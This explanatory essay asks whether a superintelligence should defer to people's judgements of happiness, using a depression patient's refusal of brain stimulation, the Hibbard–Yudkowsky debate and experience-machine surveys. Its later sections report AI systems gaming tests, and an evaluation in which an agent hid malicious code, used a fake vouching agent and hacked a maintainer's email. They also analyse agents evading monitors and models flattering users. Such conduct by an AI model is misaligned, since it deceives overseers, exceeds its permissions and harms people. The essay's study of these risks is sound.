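# Should a superintelligence defer to human judgements of happiness, or are human values too fickle to guide it?

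## What would it mean for a superintelligence to defer to people about happiness?

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who expect someone to build one have long argued about what it should aim at. Human happiness is one of the older suggestions, proposed by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2001. His proposal leaves open who decides what happiness is and whether a given change would bring it. The machine could leave both decisions to the people concerned. In this debate, deference means letting a person's judgement settle what happens, even where the machine's own judgement differs. The best-known objection is that people change their minds about what makes them happy too easily, and often for no good reason.

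Suppose Ruth has had depression for twenty years and no drug has helped much. A machine that understands the brain far better than any psychiatrist concludes that deep brain stimulation would make her happier. Surgeons would implant electrodes in her brain, and a stimulator in her chest would send them a weak current. Ruth refuses, and her reasons could be reasonable. Doctors use the procedure for depression only experimentally, and *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on such treatments, cites patients who felt alienated afterwards, or "like a robot". Researchers still dispute how often the stimulation itself causes this. If the machine has taken all of that into account and still expects her to be happier, what should it do?

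### Four policies

A superintelligence could use a fixed definition of happiness written by its designers and do whatever scores best on it. Suppose the definition is Ruth's average mood over the rest of her life. Her refusal of the operation then matters only as far as it affects her mood. If the operation would lift her mood by more than the coercion would lower it, operating against her will scores better than respecting her refusal.

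A superintelligence could follow Ruth's present judgement. She said no to surgery, so the surgeons would not operate. English law already holds human doctors to a similar rule. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that an adult can decide for herself, and forbids anyone to treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. The government's explanatory notes to the Act refer to a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, the judge MacDonald (2016) began from the rule that a capable adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. But if Ruth lacked the capacity to decide, others would decide for her, in her best interests. So even this very deferential rule relies on someone other than the patient to test whether her judgement counts.

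The machine could also follow what Ruth would judge if she knew more, reasoned consistently and had time to think. Under those conditions she might accept the operation. The machine would then be operating on her despite her actual refusal, on the authority of a judgement she has never made.

Or it could act on its own values. If it valued people's control over their own bodies, it would leave Ruth alone, but it would not be deferring to her, because its conduct would change if its values did, whatever she said.

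Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against assuming that a much cleverer machine would also have better values, an assumption that makes this last policy tempting. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, and he holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting grains of sand. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday. One may call the man irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a machine could predict Ruth's moods perfectly without caring about them.

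Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes more options. A machine might follow a person's instructions, her intentions, or her revealed preferences (what her choices suggest she wants). It might instead follow what she would want if she were informed and rational, what is objectively in her interest, or moral values as she or her society defines them. Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences are all ways to interpret her present judgement, and they can conflict. Ruth may say no, mean "not this year", and have spent the past month reading about surgeons. A machine that follows her present judgement still has to choose among these interpretations. Gabriel's list does not include the machine's own values.

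### Three things people call happiness

The machine concluded that Ruth would be "happier", but that word is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it. Some philosophers take the state of mind to be the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, while others take it to be satisfaction with one's life as a whole. An artist who suffers a good deal but thinks the work is worth it is satisfied with her life but gets little pleasure from it.

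Survey data show the same gap between how people rate their lives and how they feel. In a large global sample from 2010, income correlated at 0.44 with life ratings but at only 0.17 with positive feelings. If the link is causal, a machine that aims at high life ratings has much more reason to hand out money than one that aims at good moods.

Getting what one wants is also distinct, and belongs with the idea of a life that goes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a thought experiment by Robert Nozick to show the appeal of this view. A machine would give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you value most. You would believe you had written a great novel and enjoy believing it, but you would not have written one, so if that was what you wanted, you would not have got it.

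If a desire theory counts only present desires, then a furious boy who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother does best by pulling the trigger. Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result, but it doesn't help with an orphan whom monks have trained from the earliest age, and who chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. He gets what he wants and may be missing something better. So some philosophers count the desires a person would have with full information, and the same worries lead people from the present-judgement policy to the reflective one. But as noted in the encyclopedia entry, a desire theory requires that the person actually have the desire. If Ruth would want the electrodes with full information but doesn't actually want them, implanting them satisfies no desire of hers.

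Stimulation might therefore lift Ruth's mood, but leave her less satisfied with a life that no longer feels like her own and override her clearest wish. Whether it would make her happier depends on whether the designers define happiness as a good mood, satisfaction with life, or getting what one wants.

### Facts and ends

Ruth might refuse because she mistakenly thinks the operation will leave her unable to speak. Or she might know exactly what it will do and refuse because she would rather have her own low moods than good ones from a device, in which case she disagrees with the machine about what matters.

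Arguments about paternalism, the practice of overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, have long drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of a man about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, a "weak" paternalist will stop him, because he is mistaken about the means to his own ends. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist, who is also willing to correct people's values, will stop him. John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests a milder course, which is to stop the traveller just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and to let him cross if he does. A machine that treated Ruth this way would tell her what it expects, check that she understood, and then accept her answer.

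At least one existing medical tool divides the work in roughly this way. PETRUSHKA, which researchers at Oxford built to help patients and doctors choose an antidepressant, predicts how well each drug would work for a given patient, how likely she would be to stop taking it, and which side effects she might get. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, based these predictions on 130 trials with about 40,000 participants and the records of 187,757 patients in England. A patient has little comparable evidence of her own, but she can say which side effects would bother her most, and the ranking of drugs takes her answer into account before she and her doctor choose. However, the designers had already set some of the priorities by giving symptom relief, staying on the drug and side effects a third of the total weight each,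 so a patient who would put up with almost anything to feel better starts from the same equal split as everybody else.

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, reports a trial with 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the UK. In the group treated with the help of the PETRUSHKA tool, 17% stopped their drug within eight weeks, against 27% under usual care. The PETRUSHKA group also had milder depressive symptoms at 24 weeks, by about two points on a 27-point scale, but the researchers had those scores for fewer than half of the people who entered the trial, and the trial was not double-blind. Because the trial compared the whole tool with usual care, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from asking patients what they minded.

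The line between facts and ends is fairly clear for drugs and side effects, but less clear for happiness. If happiness is pleasant feeling, "This will make you happy" is a prediction. If happiness is satisfaction with one's life, the sentence is a prediction of how Ruth herself will judge her life, by standards that the operation might change. If happiness is a life that goes well for her, the sentence is a value judgement. A machine that claimed the final say on happiness as a matter of fact would therefore also be claiming the final say on ends.

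### How a machine gets its goal

All four policies need a way to give a machine a goal. The simplest is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, which the machine tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries different actions, receives the numbers, and shifts towards whatever scores higher. The numbers are its only information about what its designers meant. Gabriel mentions a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. It learned to collect points by going round in circles, and never finished the race. A fixed definition of happiness would be a reward function too, with Ruth's mood in place of the score.

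In value learning, the machine infers what people value from their choices, ratings or words instead of following a hand-written rule. One version, inverse reinforcement learning, observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. But many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If Ruth misses three appointments, she may not want treatment, or she may want it badly and be unable to get out of bed. To tell these apart, the machine needs assumptions about how rational people are, and it may not be able to learn those from behaviour alone.

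Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train chatbots. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. From many such picks a separate model learns to give every answer a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. The usual formula links scores to picks like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

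Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that raters should pick A about 73% of the time. The formula makes no distinction between a group in which 27% of raters firmly prefer B and a group in which every rater wavers. Either way the machine ends up with a record of what certain people preferred when somebody asked them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes current alignment work as relying heavily on preferences, and warns that these can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. (An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit a person's circumstances, as when someone who has had little learns to want little.)

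### The fickleness objection

If a superintelligence works from people's judgements of happiness, it matters how steady those judgements are. The objection to relying on them has the following steps.

1. People's judgements of what makes them happy change with mood, wording, time and influence.
2. Whatever guides a very powerful machine has to be stable.
3. So people's judgements cannot guide it.
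4. So the machine should use something else.

The first step is a claim about psychology, and it has some support. Research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people often work out how satisfied they are on the spot, and that finding a dime can change their answer, though how far this undermines such answers is still disputed. Bostrom remarks that people often seem content to let even their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

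A rule can stay the same while the results of following it vary. A waiter who brings whatever a customer orders follows one rule all evening, however often the customer changes her mind. Step 2 is still plausible because a superintelligence would be powerful enough to rebuild a city according to what people want one day, and if they changed their minds the next day it would be too late. The trouble comes from orders that nobody can take back. Ruth, for example, could switch the stimulator off with a remote control, but she could not undo the surgery.

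Step 3 is too strong if it means that changeable judgements carry no information. Readings from many bad thermometers will still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida, even though any one of them is a poor guide to the temperature. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about them and should not itself be the target. Someone who accepts this can still want a machine to listen to Ruth, while agreeing that it should not simply maximise what she said on Monday.

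Step 4 does not follow from the other three. They are about what is wrong with people's judgements, and an unstable guide may still be better than any other available. A fixed definition of happiness is stable, but if it is wrong it stays wrong. To work out what Ruth would think on reflection, the machine has to start from what she thinks now. Its own values would have come from training, and if that training used human ratings, the instability of the ratings went into it. So anyone who wants to overrule Ruth because she is fickle also needs to argue that one of these alternatives would serve her better, even after allowing for the times when it is mistaken and she can no longer refuse.

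## Would a machine told to make people happy stop when they objected?

Ruth's refusal protects her only if the machine stops when she refuses. Researchers have argued since at least 2003 about whether a machine built to make people happy would stop, starting with Hibbard's own design. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a far more capable machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were unhappy. In this design, an objection counts against a plan only because people who object tend to look and sound unhappy. The machine could avoid the penalty by dropping the plan, or by making them look and sound happy about it.

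### Smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy such a machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work only until it had the power to replace people. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that no intelligent machine would stick to such a crude idea of happiness. He compared the machine to a baby, which at first responds to warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother. The machine would likewise start from smiles and learn that friends, freedom and a loving family go with happiness, and drug addiction with unhappiness. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought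 of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But he presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine would come to care about people in that way.

In 2006 Yudkowsky used the proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of technical failure, meaning a program that runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its designers think it does. He now wrote of pictures instead of mannequins, asking whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of contradictory assumptions, since the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard added in an email that June that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would be better than any person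 at recognising human expressions and "will certainly not be fooled".

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smile from a smiley face, since any computer can do that by comparing the pixels. But the pictures don't determine whether it will put both in the category "happy". He imagined a machine that learns from photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and of dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. Later it comes across its first smiley faces. One rule counts them as smiles and another doesn't, and both rules fit every training example.

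Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. There are 2^9 = 512 possible pictures made of nine squares, each black or white, and 2^512 ways to sort them into "happy" and "not happy". If a trainer labels 100 of them, 2^412 ways to sort the rest remain, a number with 125 digits. The machine's method of learning therefore has to favour some rules over others, and the rule it favours may not be the one the trainer intended. Yudkowsky referred to an old story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks. Somebody had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to recognise cloudy days. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had learned from the same photographs.

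By this time Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that one set of processes keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward, while a second set learned how to act, with happiness as the first set defined it as the reward. This is a step towards deference, since people could now tell the machine that its idea of happiness was wrong. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". Hibbard also listed safeguards, such as counting a dead person as maximally unhappy so that the machine would have no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Each safeguard closes a loophole that somebody had already thought of.

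In his last reply, Hibbard pointed out that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about how to classify things. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same classifications, and people clearly agree that a tiny smiley face is not a human. He also wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article.

Six years later he retracted the idea, for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the machine would maximise its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He now considered the smiley-face argument moot. His new objection is much harder to answer than the old one, because better recognition doesn't help. The people would be real and really satisfied, and if the machine asked them whether this was happiness, they would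 say yes. This scenario is also closer to the drug in Yudkowsky's first message than to the mannequins.

### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Other writers had meanwhile imagined outcomes similar to the smiley faces. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2012 that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on "an intravenous dopamine drip". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, described a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that all these stories are incoherent. If a person proposed to make humanity happy by forcing everyone into a jar, most of us would doubt that person's sanity, so he questioned why a machine that proposed the same thing should be called superintelligent.

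Loosemore's main argument is that the machine would know its own limits. It would know that its abstract concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. If it reasoned its way to the drip and everybody protested, the protest would be strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. The story works only if the machine can't take this possibility seriously, an assumption he calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility". In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he remarks that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems.

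He thinks the assumption comes from imagining AI as a logic engine with an explicit goal and a number to maximise. He prefers designs in which many small elements settle together on whatever satisfies as many weak constraints as possible, as he believes the human brain does. In such a system, an order to maximise pleasure could not easily override everything else, because what the system knew about people would counteract it.

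Whether a protest is evidence of error depends on the machine's goal, though. If the goal is whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", their protest is evidence about whether the drip achieves it, and a machine that ignored the protest would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore says. But if the goal is to maximise pleasure in human brains, the protest shows only that the programmers wish they had given the machine a different goal. The machine may already have known that, and the drip still produces the most pleasure. Doubt about its own reasoning would only give this machine a reason to check that the dose was right for maximising pleasure.

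Kaj Sotala had defended the scenarios that Loosemore attacked, but his *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on how the machine is built. He imagines programmers testing a machine on harder and harder tasks: putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights, writing a sonnet, and explaining why "a spring day" would not do in the first line. Each task takes a lot of unspoken context about what the programmer means. A machine that ignored all such context when told to make people happy would have ignored it in the earlier tests too. It would have written a sonnet when told to stack blocks, and nobody would have gone on to give it power over the world.

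Sotala accepted this and dropped his earlier, stronger view that humanity would probably fail to convey its values even if its best minds took the utmost care. He still thought a machine would find human values harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He also saw that a machine with the wrong values could pass every test, because if it realised that its makers would change those values once they found out, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so. Good behaviour can also rest on a mistaken understanding of people. Sotala once spoke with someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who had been socially successful, even charming, despite believing until fairly late in life that people cry as a strategy to get sympathy.

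His worry about tests has since become practical. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. So good test results are decent evidence that a machine understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody can correct it.

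### Why not ask first?

Loosemore also proposed a remedy: the machine could contain "checking code" that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended, and holds back any plan that doesn't match. Yudkowsky had considered the same remedy in a 2011 paper and called it "an extremely good idea", but he warned that if the machine's preferences include "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", it might do best by rewiring the programmers' brains.

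Loosemore argues that a machine meant to check with its programmers before it acts would also check before rewiring them. He accuses Yudkowsky of adding an unstated rule that efficiency outranks everything else, when a designer could just as well give efficiency a low priority.

The two men have different designs in mind. Suppose that improving the software would raise the programmers' satisfaction to 8 out of 10, while rewiring their brains would raise it to 10. A machine that maximises satisfaction would rewire them. A machine that needs approval from the programmers as they are now would first have to describe the rewiring to them. They would refuse, and it would improve the software instead. Yudkowsky's objection rules out only the first design, which no one has to build.

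The fickleness of human judgement is a problem for the second design, Loosemore's check, as well as for Hibbard's reward. If approval means only that people say "yes", the machine can influence the result by choosing how to ask. If people's answers shift with mood and wording, a machine that predicts them well can present its plan on a good day, in the phrasing most likely to win them over. It can do this without altering anyone's brain in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind, and perhaps without lying. The programmers could forbid manipulative wording, but the machine would then need to be able to recognise it and have the goal of avoiding it. The problem is smaller for Loosemore's check than for Hibbard's reward, because a person who sees the plan can at least refuse it.

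Loosemore also claims that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction between its fallibility and its certainty, and would then rebuild itself with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. This is the least convincing part of his paper. A machine would use the goals it already has to decide how to rebuild itself. If those goals favour the drip, a new version that asks permission would be worse by the existing machine's standards.

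### Knowing and caring

In 2013, Rob Bensinger replied to an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument with a story about a genie. Someone wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and the result is a disaster. He wonders whether the genie was too stupid to understand him, too weak to do as he asked, or out to hurt him. He overlooks a fourth explanation, that the genie knew what he meant and didn't care. A superintelligence would know what people want, but if Bostrom is right that intelligence can go with almost any goal, it need not want the same thing.

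Muehlhauser had made the same point more briefly the year before. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argues that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agrees that it could, but replies that "capability does not imply motivation".

Much of the earlier quarrel confused the claim that a sufficiently capable machine will know what people mean with the claim that it will act on what it knows. Hibbard was defending the first claim when he complained of contradictory assumptions, and Yudkowsky's smiley faces did make it sound as if the machine had simply misread a picture. Loosemore's appeal to sanity also mostly supports the first claim. But Ruth is protected only if the second is true, because a machine could understand exactly why she refuses and operate anyway.

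Bensinger added an argument against telling the machine to adopt our real values as soon as it is clever enough to work them out. Somebody has to put that instruction into an early version, which isn't yet clever enough to understand it. That version would then steer its own development by a rough and possibly wrong idea of what the instruction meant.

Hibbard conceded in the dialogue that people's preferences are inconsistent and change over time ("propaganda works", he noted). But he thought this mattered less than it seemed, because nearly everyone ranks human extinction at or near the bottom. A machine that learned its values from people could get a lot wrong and still avoid the worst. Muehlhauser objected that some people do think extinction would be better than the status quo, and that "human" itself needs a definition, which would have to settle whether a mind copied onto a computer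 counts. Hibbard still has a point against the fickleness objection, since people's judgements can vary a lot on most matters but stay steady on a few important ones. But that steadiness only helps a machine that aims at what people value. Hibbard himself worried more about machines that served only their rich and powerful owners. Such a machine might well stop when its owners objected, but not when other people did.

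### After language models

Language models have largely borne out the first claim. When asked whether people who want to be happy would accept a compulsory dopamine drip, a current model will answer that they would not and explain why. Sotala noticed an early sign of this in 2015, when he wrote that even a program that only learned to judge whether English sentences were valid would also learn a good deal about the world.

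This also challenges the order of events in Bensinger's argument. The models came to understand ordinary human wishes while their makers could still retrain them, so engineers can give an instruction such as "do what the user means" to a system that already understands it. Carlsmith's plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) starts from that point. Its first step is to get models to follow instructions reliably when they could not successfully turn against people, and the harder task is to make them do the same when they could. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a machine with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the occasions that matter. If he is right, a machine needs to stop when Ruth says no, even if it could get away with continuing, but it doesn't need to love her or share her tastes.

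Yudkowsky thinks critics have misread his prediction. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building, and who owns a device that makes any outcome he specifies come true. He specifies that she should get as far as possible from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device has a "Regret Button" and steers away from any future in which the owner presses it, so it drops a flaming beam on him before he can reach the button. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay was about how much one has to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could "predict or understand".

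The record mostly supports him. The device in the story isn't intelligent, and in 2006 he had already told Hibbard that a superintelligence could distinguish a smiley from a smile. But the essay also says there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That sounds less hopeless once a machine contains a fairly good account of human morality that an engineer might direct it to follow.

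In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) accept that nobody has to list every human desire if a machine can have the goal of doing what people are trying to do. But they doubt that present training methods are precise enough to instil that goal. Even if a machine acts nicely 95% of the time today, they argue, that is little evidence of how it would act with far more options. They imagine a machine that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might hold humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s, however badly they fit later on, or it might let people's values change but nudge them towards its own preferences. They call these examples, not predictions, and the examples don't show how likely such failures are. Still, both show that a machine could care about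 what people want, know that it changes, and handle the change badly.

Christiano has a more direct reason for doubt, based on how companies train their models. He helped invent RLHF, which trains models on human ratings, and in November 2026 he spoke in Toronto alongside the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid", because it rewards a model for scoring well and not for helping anyone. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

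That agent hadn't been told to make anyone happy, and the maintainer wasn't one of the people instructing it, so the case doesn't test Loosemore's checking code. But it is evidence against the hope that a machine that understands people will therefore treat their resistance as a sign that it has gone wrong. The case is also awkward for Loosemore because language models are neural networks, which he thought were more like his preferred design than the logic engines he blamed for the nightmare stories. He could fairly reply that he wanted many weak constraints to govern the goals as well, whereas this kind of training optimises a network for a single score.

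Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind such behaviour. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, and an agent that obeys the safety rules completes it half the time, for an average of 5. An agent that breaks the rules always completes it, but a monitor catches it one time in five and takes away 20 points. It averages 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, so training favours breaking the rules. If the monitor caught three violations in ten, the average would drop to 4 and obeying would score higher, but further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. According to Baum, an agent trained this way can come to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people intended, though it may still explain the rule very well when asked. Loosemore assumed that a capable machine would take a protest as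 evidence, but Baum's analysis suggests that training can teach a machine to treat one as an obstacle without making it any less capable.

When the score is people's approval, the result is milder and closer to Hibbard's second design. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu counts user approval among the imperfect measures that AI models are trained to maximize, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they like to hear, among the results. A flattering model gets fewer objections, but not because it does what people would want if they saw through the flattery. Another paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), still retells Yudkowsky's fable about Hibbard's machine alongside a discussion of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a program exploits a loophole to score well, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

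In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano describes the aim as a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it. He thinks repairing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Yudkowsky and Soares care less about whether a machine gets "what we mean" right than about whether it lets people change it once they notice a mistake, a disposition researchers call corrigibility. A corrigible machine would stop when the people responsible for it told it to, even if it was certain they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect corrigibility to be hard to preserve as machines become more capable, because a machine that lets people redirect it has to give up some of its power to steer towards its own goals.

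## Do people want happiness, and can they predict what will bring it?

A machine that stops when Ruth objects still needs a goal when she doesn't. If people want things besides happiness, a machine that aims only at happiness will sometimes work against them. If people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, the machine can't simply take Ruth's word for how she would feel with the electrodes in. Either problem can occur without the other, since a person could want only happiness and be very bad at finding it, or know exactly what would make her happiest and choose something else.

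### The experience machine

Hedonism about well-being is the theory that only pleasure makes a life better in itself for the person living it, and only pain makes it worse. Friends, knowledge or a Nobel Prize help only through the pleasure they bring. Nozick introduced his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as a counterexample. Life in the machine would be more pleasant than life outside, so according to hedonism it would be better for anyone who plugged in, but Nozick expected most readers to refuse. People plugged in for two years at a time in the first version, but for life in the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes. You forget having plugged in, and everyone else can plug in too, so you don't have to stay outside to help them.

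Most people do refuse. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. This doesn't prove that reality is good for them, just as a widespread wish to be rich wouldn't prove that wealth is good for people. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation: so many people would give up pleasure to stay in touch with reality because reality is part of what makes a life go well. That inference is weak if something else explains the refusals equally well.

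Some of the other explanations are mundane. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused rejected some part of the story. For instance, they worried that the machine would break down. Others wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, which the story tells readers to ignore. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did so had imagined the scenario wrongly in ways like these.

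### Already plugged in

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, reversed the story. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that they had mistakenly spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and asked whether they would like to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results when the paper came out in 2010. 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

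De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Many people who imagine already being in the machine want to stay there, just as people outside it want to stay out. If he is right, Nozick's readers may have refused the machine because they wanted to keep the life they had, and would have kept a simulated one almost as readily. Their refusals would be much weaker evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds this view and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

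The experiment had only about 24 students for each version, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 72%. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original question to the same students, so the comparison with the 84% is between different groups. His results don't fit hedonism either, because half of the students turned down a millionaire's life in Monaco, which ought to be more pleasant than an ordinary student's.

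The philosopher Basil Smith objected that a preference for one's present life needn't be a bias, because someone who unplugs loses everybody she has known, and it is rational to mind that. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested how much this matters. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that would supply enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 58% thought it best for them to refuse. He then told 101 others that their families and friends had all gone into separate machines and would be permanently out of reach. Only 32% of this second group refused. Much of what looked like attachment to reality was therefore attachment to particular people. Since the machine offered convincing copies of them both times, the attachment was to the real people.

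Weijers had earlier tried to remove the status quo from the question. In his 2013 paper, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has to pick one permanently. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. 55% of the students said the machine would be best for Boris.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that a person can value reality and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. This would also explain why De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison much more often than to Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. When asked to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said anything like "it makes no difference". This weakens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's complaint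 that people weren't offered that answer. The encyclopedia also objects, more convincingly, that when choosing reality means giving up no happiness, even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough reason to choose it. So Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

These surveys don't provide the refutation of hedonism that Nozick wanted, but they do suggest that people weigh pleasure against reality and the company of real people. The answers also seem to depend a good deal on whether people imagine starting outside the experience machine or already inside it. This matters for a superintelligence that asks permission, because most people will refuse if it asks before plugging them in, while perhaps half will want to stay if it asks afterwards.

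Unlike Nozick's machine, the electrodes would change Ruth's mood but leave her in the real world. A closer comparison is a pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven described to participants in 2018, which would make life far more pleasant without affecting how people perceive the world. The pill was favoured by 53%, compared with 29% for the experience machine, so about half of people seem willing to give up having a mood that fits their circumstances. Far fewer favour a life of pleasure and nothing else. In a 2021 survey at a Chinese university, only 5.3% thought it would be good to aim for a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant high, rather like heroin. That is close to the dopamine drip, although people asked about everybody's future may answer with their moral views as well as their views of what would be good for them.

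### The pill that replaces science

Yudkowsky made his own version of the argument in a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which begins with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock expected pills to simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and might be more fun, but said he would make sure never to take them. He objects to the assumption that every human desire is ultimately a desire for happiness. When he wants to find something out, he wants the discovery itself rather than the feeling of having made it.

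His refusal can't be a mistake about what would make him happier, because he accepts Stock's prediction and still says no. But it is one man's answer, and it could reflect status quo bias, since he already had a life he liked.

A hedonist can reply in two ways. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. On this account, Yudkowsky came to want real discoveries because discovering things felt good, so his wanting them is no evidence that they are valuable apart from the pleasure. But the account must also cover the desire to turn down more pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who refuse the machine look like counterexamples, and that Silverstein has to attribute unconscious motives to them to explain their refusal. The second reply, a weaker version of the first, is more plausible. People find the thought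 of plugging in upsetting and may refuse so that they don't feel upset now, much as they put off going to the dentist.

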